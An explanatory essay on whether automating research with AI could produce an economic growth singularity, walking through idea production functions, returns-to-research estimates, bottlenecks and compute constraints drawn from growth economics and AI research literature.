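# Could automating research cause an economic growth singularity?

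## Research, diminishing returns and what a growth singularity is

In the milder version of an economic growth singularity, an economy's growth rate rises without limit. In the extreme version, its output becomes infinite on a particular date. In standard theories of growth, research improves technology, better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can pay for more research. This loop could in principle produce either version, but the need for human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly, has kept it in check.

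The Stanford economist Charles I. Jones points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Meanwhile, the number of researchers has multiplied. If researchers produce growth, this increase should have made growth much faster. It hasn't, so something has offset the extra effort. What would happen if machines did the research, and companies could add researchers as fast as they could build computers?

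### Why growth comes down to ideas

Any number of people can use the same idea at once. Economists call this property nonrivalry, and Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for work that put it at the centre of growth theory. In Jones's example, a million workers need a million computers, but they can all run a spreadsheet program that somebody wrote once.

A country can double its output by doubling its physical inputs, building a copy of every factory on similar land, each with as many workers as the original. The copies can use the same blueprints, so if the blueprints also improve, output more than doubles. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per worker. When the population grows, the existing machines are shared among more workers, but everyone can still use all the existing ideas, and some of the extra people will come up with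 new ones.

### The idea production function

One short equation, the idea production function, describes how fast the stock of ideas grows:

g_A ∝ R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from each unit of labour and capital combined. g_A is the growth rate of A, so g_A = 0.02 means that technology improves by 2% a year. R is research input, which so far has mostly meant the number of researchers. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

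The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster discoveries come when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5. This shortfall, called the parallelisation penalty, arises because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder research gets as technology advances. Economists call this effect "fishing out" because the easiest ideas are found first. If β = 2, the same researchers produce only a quarter of the percentage growth once technology has doubled. For example, according to Jones, doubling the density of transistors on computer chips took 18 times as much research effort by the end of a roughly fifty-year period as in the early 1970s.

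Old discoveries can still help researchers when β is positive. If β is between 0 and 1, a fixed group of researchers adds more to technology each year in absolute terms, but the percentage growth rate falls. If β is above 1, the absolute additions shrink too.

Now suppose technology grows at a constant rate. The right-hand side of the equation then has to stay constant too. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of research input (call it g_R), while A^(−β) shrinks at β times g_A. The two cancel when λ·g_R = β·g_A, which gives

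g_A = (λ/β) · g_R = r · g_R

The returns to research, r = λ/β, is the percentage rise in technology that a lasting 1% rise in research input eventually produces. If r is 0.5, research input has to grow by 4% a year to keep technology growing by 2%.

This steady state comes from Jones (1995), *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models, including Romer's, in effect set β to zero, so a bigger research workforce meant a permanently higher growth rate. Jones showed that data from industrialised countries contradict this. With a positive β, a bigger workforce raises the level of technology, but growth lasts only if the workforce keeps growing. Such models are called semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on a factor set outside it.

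Eventually, R can grow no faster than the population. A country can move more of its people into research, but the share cannot pass 100%. It can also keep them in school longer, but lives are finite. If the population levels off, R does too, and g_A falls towards zero. Technology still improves (with β = 1, by the same absolute amount every year), but each gain is a smaller percentage of the existing level.

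Population growth accounts for only about 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of yearly US growth since the 1950s, according to a calculation that Jones calls "back of the envelope". Rising education contributed about 0.5 points, a rising share of people in work 0.2, and a rising share of people in research 0.7. The remaining 0.3 came from better use of people and capital, for example as discrimination kept fewer women and Black Americans out of jobs that suited them. All of these sources except population growth eventually run out, and US educational attainment has already flattened. On this account, the economy cannot sustain 2% growth, and growth should slow unless research input can grow in some other way.

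### Good's argument and its missing premise

Machines could be that source, and the claim that they would set off a runaway process is older than the growth models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good argued that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, and that people would not need to invent anything after the first such machine.

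The word "unquestionably" is too strong, because the improvements could shrink even if each machine can improve on the last. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) pointed out in *The Singularity* that the argument depends on an assumption he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain in one generation instead yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, each machine is still smarter than the last, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it began. This is a harsher kind of diminishing returns than fishing out, which slows technological progress but puts no ceiling on technology.

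An explosion can also fail to happen even if each machine makes improvements faster than its predecessor did. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, describes a case in which the speed of improvement rises with the logarithm of intelligence. Progress then keeps accelerating forever, but intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly. The post argues that machine design may well resemble chess in this respect.

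Some evidence supports that sort of pattern. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's reply to Chalmers cites work finding that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because chess ratings are already on a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds by about ten, so linear gains in ratings are exponential gains in odds. Chalmers concedes the general problem that, for almost any measure of intelligence on which the argument works, there is a rescaled measure on which it fails.

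In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky, an early writer on machine superintelligence, recast Good's claim as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence to produce more of it. Growth theorists ask much the same question about technology, with the advantage that A has a natural scale, its effect on output.

### Exponential growth and the two singularities

The missing premise comes down to the value of one number, δ (delta), in the equation

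dA/dt = c · A^(1+δ)

Here dA/dt is the yearly increase in technology and c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g_A = c · A^δ.

If δ is zero, the growth rate is c at every level of technology, so growth is exponential. If δ is negative, the growth rate falls as technology advances. This happens in an economy with a fixed number of human researchers, where δ = −β.

If δ is positive, every advance raises the growth rate, and technology becomes infinite in a finite time. This is called a Type II singularity, or hyperbolic growth. An argument that Chalmers traces to Ray Solomonoff and Yudkowsky illustrates it. If computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six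 months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings take only four years in total.

A Type I singularity is the milder case, in which the growth rate rises without bound but output is finite at every date. The equation produces it if δ is zero and c keeps rising. If c doubles every twenty years, growth rises from 2% to 4% to 8% and eventually exceeds any given rate. Both labels come from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019).

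Automated research can raise δ because advances in technology then increase the research input. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) sets out the simplest case, in which machines do the research and their number grows in proportion to technology. Replacing R with A in the idea production function gives g_A ∝ A^(λ−β), so δ = λ − β. Fishing out still slows growth, but the increasing number of machine researchers now counteracts it.

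### How long until the blow-up

When δ is positive, the time left until technology reaches infinity is

T = 1/(δ · g0)

where g0 is the growth rate at the start. (Solving the equation gives A^(−δ) = A0^(−δ) · (1 − δ·g0·t), where A0 is the starting level, and A becomes infinite when the bracket hits zero.) Take δ = 0.5. If technology starts out growing at 2% a year, the blow-up is 100 years away. If it starts out at 100% a year, the blow-up is 2 years away. The feedback is equally strong in both cases.

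The slow case looks like this, with growth compounding continuously:

| Year | Growth rate | Technology, relative to start | Same, at a steady 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 6.0 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | 7.2 |

For half a century an observer would see growth drift from 2% to 4%. Nearly everything dramatic happens in the last decade.

Crossing the threshold at δ = 0 therefore doesn't determine when a singularity would happen, and an economy below the threshold can change more over the next decade than one above it. An economy with δ = 0.5 and a starting growth rate of 2% improves its technology by 23% in ten years. One with δ = −0.1 and a starting rate of 100% has a growth rate that falls from the first day, and it will never have a singularity of either type, but its technology improves about a thousandfold in the same ten years.

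### What a real economy could do

No real economy can produce infinite output. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, an earlier version of their survey, say that basic physics rules out both this and eternal exponential growth. They think growth could still resemble one of these paths for a while, until land, energy or some other input becomes scarce. Chalmers likewise accepts that physics limits intelligence, but doubts that human brains are anywhere near those limits. The useful question is how far and for how long growth would follow such a path.

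People often use the word "singularity" for several different claims. AI might make research faster. AI progress might become self-sustaining, and keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. The world economy might go through explosive growth, meaning growth of about 30% a year or more for any length of time. Or output might head toward infinity, as it does in the equations. Research could speed up without causing explosive growth, and explosive growth could happen without output heading toward infinity. Explosive growth alone would be extraordinary, because ten years at 30% would multiply output nearly fourteenfold, which takes more than 130 years at 2%.

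Scarce inputs can also slow growth long before physical limits do, and how much they slow it depends on how easily one input can replace another. Trammell and Korinek give the extreme example of left and right shoes, where a thousand extra left shoes are worthless to someone with one right shoe. Inputs are gross complements when the scarcer one limits output in this way, even if less strictly, and gross substitutes when plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, as factory-made goods can for handmade ones.

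The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of 1. This elasticity is the percentage by which buyers shift towards an input, relative to the others, when its relative price falls by 1%. Suppose two equally important inputs start in equal supply and one then grows without limit. In the standard formula, output can at most double if the elasticity is 0.5, but it grows without limit if the elasticity is 2.

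Research needs experiments, equipment and data as well as thinking. If these are gross complements, a laboratory with a million machine theorists and one test bench will soon be limited by the speed of the test bench. An essential task that improves slowly and holds back everything else is called a bottleneck or weak link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but expects weak links to slow the acceleration.

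## What growth theory says about automating research

Weak links matter most while machines can do only part of the work. Aghion and colleagues therefore treat automation as machines gradually taking over tasks, a process that began long before AI with inventions such as the spinning jenny and the steam engine. In their model, research consists of many tasks, such as sequencing genomes, running experiments and analysing data. People can do all of these tasks, and machines can do a share of them.

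### Taking over research task by task

If the tasks are gross complements, automating some of them and then stopping gives research only a one-off boost. Machines become so plentiful that their own tasks no longer hold anything up, and the tasks left to people set the pace. Suppose people still do a share h of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, which is below 1. Even with unlimited machines, research input cannot exceed

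R_max = L · h^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers. If σ = 0.5, the limit is L/h². Automating half the tasks then raises it fourfold, because each remaining task gets twice as many people and only half as many tasks are left to cause delays. Automating 90% of the tasks raises the limit 100-fold, and automating 99% raises it 10,000-fold. These are big gains, but once research input reaches the limit, fishing out brings growth back down to the rate that population growth can support.

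Automation could also continue indefinitely. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, the limit rises by 2% a year (again with σ = 0.5), as if the human research workforce were growing by 2%. With r = 0.5, technology could then grow by 1% a year forever, even with a constant population. Growth would be faster, but this isn't a singularity of either type, because the pace of automation never increases.

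In Aghion and colleagues' model, a singularity with σ below 1 requires machines to do every research task. Even that may not be enough, because ideas must also not get harder to find too quickly. Without a parallelisation penalty (λ = 1), this condition amounts to β < 1 for a Type II singularity. Research gets harder partly because people need ever longer to learn what others have discovered. AI might help with this, since it could absorb far more of that knowledge. But Aghion and colleagues argue that AI would not help if research gets harder because the easy discoveries have already been made.

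Their remaining objection is that natural laws might limit essential physical processes. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and face a thermodynamic limit on their efficiency. A superintelligence might find ways around many physical obstacles, and the explosion in intelligence would then spread to the rest of the economy. But if some essential process has a hard limit, output could remain limited even if intelligence became unlimited.

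### How high the returns have to be

In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek consider, machines do all the research but production still depends on people. In this case δ = λ − β, so a Type II singularity requires λ > β, or equivalently r > 1.

The estimate they use for the whole economy is r = 1/3, well short of that. Automating research still raises steady growth, but not by much. Let n be the rate of population growth. With human researchers, technology grows at r·n, or n/3. With machine researchers, research input grows at n + g_A, because a larger population builds more machines and better technology lets each person build more of them. Setting g_A = r·(n + g_A) gives

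g_A = n · r/(1 − r) = n/2

If the population grows by 1% a year, automating all the world's research raises the long-run growth of technology from 0.33% to 0.5%.

Growth could be much faster during the transition. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Research effort could therefore multiply many times before a shortage of people to build chips held it back. This progress might also produce machines that can do all other work, in which case growth would never settle at n/2.

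The condition is weaker if capital can partly make up for scarce labour in production. Suppose output is

Y ∝ A · K^α

where K is capital, α is capital's share of output and 1 − α is labour's share. (Labour is constant, so it drops out.) If the economy invests a constant share of its output, K eventually grows in proportion to Y. Then K ∝ A·K^α, and so K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)). With α = 1/3, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises capital and output by 1.5%, because the extra output pays for machines that produce still more output. Putting K in place of R in the idea production function gives

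g_A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

so a Type II singularity requires λ/(1−α) > β. With α = 1/3, r has to exceed only 2/3.

By the same calculation, a singularity can happen without complete automation. If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is exactly 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case) and machines do a share f of them, 1% more machines always raises research input by f%, however many machines there already are. The condition for a singularity becomes f·λ/(1−α) > β. In an example adapted from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half the tasks in research and half in production, λ is 1 and β is 0.5. The left-hand side is then 1, so there is a singularity even though people still do half the tasks. But this result fails if the elasticity is even slightly below 1, because the human tasks eventually become a bottleneck.

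### Automating production

Machines that produce goods can transform growth without doing any research. If they can replace workers completely, output is roughly Y = A·K, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines, and machines can build more machines without more workers. Suppose each machine produces output worth half its cost every year, and the economy invests 40% of its output. The stock of machines then grows by 20% a year, before wear and tear, even if technology doesn't improve. If technology also improves at a steady rate, the growth rate keeps rising, which is a Type I singularity.

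This is why Trammell and Korinek are more confident about the effects of automating production than about those of automating research. Today a shortage of workers limits what capital accumulation can add to growth, and removing that shortage speeds up growth directly. Automated research still has to overcome fishing out. Automating production doesn't guarantee fast growth, though, because machines that were very expensive to build would multiply slowly.

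If machines do both jobs, α rises to 1 and λ/(1−α) becomes infinite. Any positive returns to research are then enough for a Type II singularity.

If production also requires a fixed natural resource, steady technological progress leads to very fast exponential growth rather than ever-accelerating growth. Trammell and Korinek call this resource land, and put the share of income that goes to natural resources at under 5%. If that share stays at 5%, full automation can raise capital's share only to 95%. Output then grows 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times as fast as technology, compared with 1.5 times when capital's share is one third. Technology growth of 1% a year would give output growth of 20%. If machines also do the research, the singularity returns unless r is below 0.05.

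| Who does the work | Condition for a Type II singularity | Smallest r needed |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do all research, and people are a bottleneck in production | λ > β | 1 |
| Machines do all research, and production is Cobb–Douglas with α = 1/3 | λ/(1−α) > β | 0.67 |
| Machines do everything, and resources earn 5% of income | λ/0.05 > β | 0.05 |
| Machines do everything, with no resource limit | Always met | Any r above 0 |

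Resources' share of income might not stay at 5%. If resources are gross complements to everything else, that share rises towards 100% as machines become plentiful. Output can then grow only as fast as people or machines find ways to get more from each unit of resources. If λ is below β, growth eventually slows even if everything is automated. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this limit to bind soon, because the resource share isn't noticeably rising and humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. They expect growth to accelerate for a substantial period first.

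### Would AI face the same returns as people?

The discussion so far has assumed that λ and β are the same for machine researchers as for human ones. Trammell and Korinek give reasons to think AI could do better. Human research can grow only by adding separate brains, which communicate slowly through speech and writing. Extra computing power could instead go into larger, better integrated minds, which might reduce the parallelisation penalty and so raise λ. Larger minds could also consider combinations of ideas that no human can hold at once. If that human limitation is part of why ideas get harder to find, β would be lower for AI.

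As human research expands, it draws in less able people, which lowers the measured returns. A company that wants more AI researchers can avoid this by running more copies of its best one. Hardware and software research, which make AI researchers cheaper, also seem to have had higher returns than research in general.

Some knowledge comes only from doing things in the real world. Companies learn how a factory, a drug or a product behaves partly by using it. If this kind of information is a gross complement to thinking, then even with millions of brilliant virtual researchers, research would eventually speed up only as the economy expanded and generated more of it. There may also be a limit to how much extra parallel research can speed up discovery.

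### When faster innovation destroys its own profits

Research also has to be profitable for companies to invest in it. A company that invents a better product earns high profits only until a competitor improves on it, a process economists call creative destruction. Faster innovation therefore shortens the time a company has to recover its costs.

Aghion and colleagues show that AI could be bad for growth. In their model, every innovation takes two steps. First a new general technology arrives, and then human researchers invent a product that uses it. If AI makes the first step almost instant, new products become obsolete so quickly that nobody wants to pay people to invent them. In the limit, human research stops and growth falls to zero.

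This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If machines can also do the second step, growth can explode again. If speeding up the first step costs money, companies lose the incentive to pay for it before growth collapses, but growth can still collapse if AI becomes cheap enough.

Trammell and Korinek note that in many models of creative destruction, capital is already the only input to research, yet growth doesn't explode. Companies in these models could do much more research, but it wouldn't be profitable. A government could get around this limit by funding research directly.

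AI could also change the kind of research that people choose to do. In a simulation in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), automation makes AI steadily better at combining existing ideas, but researchers respond by combining ideas that are closer together. Past a certain level of automation, the loss from this shift outweighs the gains, and further automation slows the growth of knowledge.

### Several feedback loops at once

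The conditions above treat technology as a single thing. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, separate it into AI software (S), computer hardware (H) and all other technology (A). Progress in one area can then make research in the others faster. Growth leads to a Type II singularity if

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

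Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in goods production (Y) or in one of the three kinds of research. Each r is the returns to one of those kinds of research. The share of output that pays for labour tasks, whether people or AI do them, is 1 − α.

The formula is easiest to understand by following what happens after a 1% increase in AI labour. The amount of AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how efficient the chips are and how many chips the economy can afford, and each term shows how the extra 1% feeds back into one of these:

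- **f_S·r_S (software):** Research input in software rises by f_S%, which eventually makes software f_S·r_S% more efficient. The same chips can then run that much more AI labour.
- **f_H·r_H (hardware):** Better chip designs increase AI labour in the same way.
- **f_Y (production):** AI workers produce more goods. Once the economy has built up the capital to go with them, output is f_Y% higher and can pay for f_Y% more chips.
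- **f_A·r_A/(1−α) (all other technology):** General technology improves by f_A·r_A%. Output rises by more than that, because of the same capital accumulation that weakened the condition earlier, and again pays for more chips.

The software and hardware terms are technological feedback loops. The other two are economic feedback loops, since they make society rich enough to buy more computing power. If the four effects add up to more than 1%, each round of growth is larger than the last.

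Feedback loops that are each too weak to cause a singularity can cause one together. If r is 1/3 in all three kinds of research, α is 1/3, and AI does all the research but none of the production, the sum is 0 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2, or about 1.17. This exceeds 1, so there is a singularity. With the same returns, AI would need to do only about 46% of the tasks in every sector, including production, to cause a singularity. The earlier result that r must exceed 1 therefore depends partly on which feedback loops a model leaves out.

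### Bottlenecks and the speed of automation

The 46% figure is suspect because it again depends on an elasticity of exactly 1 between tasks. If tasks are gross complements, extra AI labour adds less and less as it becomes plentiful, and the contribution of each loop shrinks towards zero. In that case, no fixed level of partial automation is enough, even 99%.

Davidson and colleagues reply that automation wouldn't stay fixed. Better AI can take over more tasks, and if the share left to people shrinks fast enough, the singularity survives. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how fast is enough for AI software research, holding the number of chips and human researchers constant. If A measures how much research a chip can do on the tasks that AI has already taken over, self-sustaining acceleration requires both

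r > 1 and r·m/(1−σ) > 1

where m is the percentage by which the human share of tasks shrinks each time A rises by 1%. If r is 1.25 and σ is 0.5, m has to be above 0.4, which means that every doubling of efficiency must remove about a quarter of the remaining human tasks.

Neither kind of progress can make up for a lack of the other. If AI gets more efficient without learning new tasks, the human tasks hold everything back. If it learns new tasks without getting more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. But AI never has to take over the last task. In Tadepalli's model it never does, and research can still accelerate without limit because the human share keeps falling towards zero. (The model covers only the thinking involved in research, so a shortage of computing power for experiments could still get in the way.)

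If people must do some tasks forever, the condition eventually fails, but research input could grow a lot first. For example, if 1% of research tasks can never be automated and σ is 0.5, research input could still rise to 10,000 times what the human researchers could achieve alone. At r = 1/3, that would eventually make technology about 22 times better than it would otherwise be, equivalent to about 155 years of progress at 2% a year. At r = 1, it would be 10,000 times better.

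Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that feedback can strengthen as technology advances yet produce only a Type I singularity, as when dA/dt = A·log(A). The usual equation, with its fixed exponent δ, can't produce this result because any δ above zero leads to a Type II singularity.

Ord argues that the crucial quantity is the time taken by one round of the feedback loop, such as building a new AI system and putting it to work on its successor. Unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and a Type II singularity is impossible. In the earlier example, computing speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months. If no doubling can take less than a month, every doubling after the fifth takes a month. Computing speed then rises about 4,000-fold every year but never becomes infinite.

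## Measured returns to research and AI's current effect on research

All the thresholds so far depend on r, which researchers have to estimate from the history of research. They usually assume a steady state, where g_A = r · g_R, and divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research input.

### The whole economy and computer chips

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb took this approach to the US economy and to several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research input by dividing national spending on intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers, to estimate roughly how many researchers the money could hire. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho calculate that TFP in these data grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research input grew by 5.15%, a ratio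 of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a slightly different calculation and got 0.32, or about 1/3.

Returns to research look far better for computer chips. The number of chip researchers has grown only about a fifth as fast as chips have improved, so r is about 5. This is compatible with the 18-fold rise in the effort needed to double transistor density, because that rise is only about four doublings of research effort, and each came with about five doublings of density.

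But Trammell and Korinek warn that r is 5 only if chip research got no help from other fields. Chipmakers have also relied on advances in optics, chemistry and software, and the count of chip researchers leaves out the people who made those advances. If half the growth in density came from other fields, r for chip research would be 2.5, and automating chip research alone would bring correspondingly less progress. Bloom and colleagues knew about this problem and left out the falling price of light because they couldn't work out how to count all the research behind it, from electric generators to LEDs.

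The figure for the whole economy may be too low, because it doesn't allow for the fall in researchers' average ability as research expanded. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that correcting for this raises r to about 3/5, which implies that effective input grew only a little over half as fast as in the uncorrected figures. Even 3/5 is below the 2/3 needed for a singularity when machines do all the research and people still do much of the production, though it would be more than enough if several feedback loops worked together.

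Both figures assume that research input drives productivity. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the idea production function to the US data, they could not reject the possibility that λ is zero, meaning that extra research has no effect (p = 0.13). A poor measure of research input, or TFP too noisy to show the effect, is a more likely explanation than research not mattering. The case for r = 1/3 therefore rests heavily on prior belief.

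### Software

Whether AI progress could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips depends mostly on software. Software progress is usually measured by how much computing power a program needs to reach a given result. If it needs half as much to reach the same score, its efficiency has doubled.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues converted 255 measurements of the engine's playing strength into gains in efficiency, and used the number of tests per day as research input. They estimated an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

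Dividing the growth rates would have given a very different estimate of returns, 2.4, because Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. That ratio measures returns only in a steady state, and Stockfish wasn't in one. With the fitted values of λ (0.39) and β (0.48), testing was growing too slowly to sustain such fast progress, and efficiency's growth rate should have been falling by about a sixth every year. A field still working through its early gains can therefore appear to have much higher returns than it really has.

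For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing in the field. They combined these data with deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and β. Their central estimates run from 1.1 to 3.5, and the uncertainty ranges are wide.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) compared progress in AI software with growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that r is probably above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated r at 1.2 for computer vision. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated it separately for vision and language models, and both estimates were above 1.

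The most recent estimate, by Tadepalli, mainly measures the computing power needed to run AI rather than to train it. Running AI is more relevant because it determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. The computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year, judging by the prices of openly available models. Pooling this with three estimates based on training lowered the figure to 2.5-fold. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. This gives r = 1.07, meaning that efficiency doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of staff.

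| Source | What improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
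| Forethought | Several kinds of AI and other software | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the running costs of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The estimates aren't independent, since several rely on similar data about the same few fields, and most use the simple growth ratio or something close to it. The chess result, which has the best data and doesn't assume a steady state, is the only central estimate below 1. But chess is also the field furthest from modern AI research, so this result doesn't show that the other estimates are wrong.

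Self-sustaining acceleration also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and Tadepalli is more optimistic about this condition. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a skilled person. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. On these figures, each doubling of efficiency removes about 58% of the remaining human tasks, while self-sustaining acceleration requires only about 22%. This assumes that METR's tasks resemble AI research and that AI will keep progressing to longer tasks at the same pace.

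Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Better data on efficiency growth would do the most to settle the question, because efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other input.

### Limits on parallel research

Even a perfect estimate of r would not determine λ and β separately, because r is only the ratio of λ to β. Research input and TFP in the United States have risen so closely together that 66 years of data provide only about three years' worth of information for telling λ and β apart, so both could be large or both could be tiny.

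The timing depends on the sizes of λ and β, as well as on their ratio, r. Suppose machines do all the research and r is 1.5. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, then δ is 0.3, and technology that starts out growing at 100% a year reaches infinity in about 3.3 years. If λ is 0.09 and β is 0.06, r is still 1.5, but δ is 0.03 and the same process takes 33 years.

There may also be a limit to how much research can usefully happen at once. The standard equation has no such limit, so it implies that enough researchers could advance technology at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to test changes, see the results and try again. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator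 of the factory, would raise the limit by letting more engineers work at the same time.

The outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual conditions for an explosion still apply. If it rises more slowly, but faster than technology, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

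Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been a tighter limit than this ceiling, so past growth provides little evidence about it. In his model, better software alone can't cause an explosion if r for AI software is below 1, but because of the ceiling, an r above 1 doesn't guarantee one. AI researchers might raise the ceiling a lot, since new copies need no training and can share all their notes, but a single large increase wouldn't remove it.

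Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment by METR, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. This is evidence against an explosion driven only by running more of today's agents. But the agents' results come from a single run, and the test doesn't separate the limits of parallel work from the agents' inability to find harder ideas.

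### Computing power for experiments

A fixed stock of chips might hold back AI research, no matter how many AI researchers it can run, because experiments also need chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing power can replace researchers, using the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing power per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well above 1, the dividing line between complements and substitutes.

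Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. Because leading models have grown enormously, the cost of a nearly full-scale experiment has risen sharply, and faster than pay. This change gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Acceleration could then sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips only if ideas got easier to find (a negative β), which they consider fairly implausible.

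It is hard to choose between these results. The data on raw computing power are better, but if that model were right, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer so drastically. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Any constant ratio would give the same elasticity, but if the true ratio changed over time, the result based on experiments could be badly wrong.

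Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms would reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could support a growing number of experiments. This argument holds if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model of full-scale experiments, more efficient algorithms don't help, because they improve the leading models and the experiments in the same proportion, and researchers still need to test ideas at the new frontier.

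Estimates of r also depend on whether they count computing power as a research input. Most count only people, although companies' stocks of chips have grown at least as fast as their staff. Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research input, including chips, has tripled every year. Using that growth rate instead of staff growth in Tadepalli's calculation lowers r from 1.07 to 0.84.

### Gains that depend on scale

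*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence against another assumption behind the standard measure of efficiency, that a better algorithm helps small and large models equally. Some of the most important advances, including the switch to the transformer design behind today's language models, saved far more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of tens of thousands for companies training the largest models, but by much less for developers of small models.

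Cunningham and colleagues put progress in the main stage of training at about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. With staff growing 2.4-fold a year in both cases, these rates imply an r of about 0.5 at small scale and 1.1 at the frontier. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the higher figure might no longer apply, because researchers couldn't keep moving to the larger scales where new algorithms help most.

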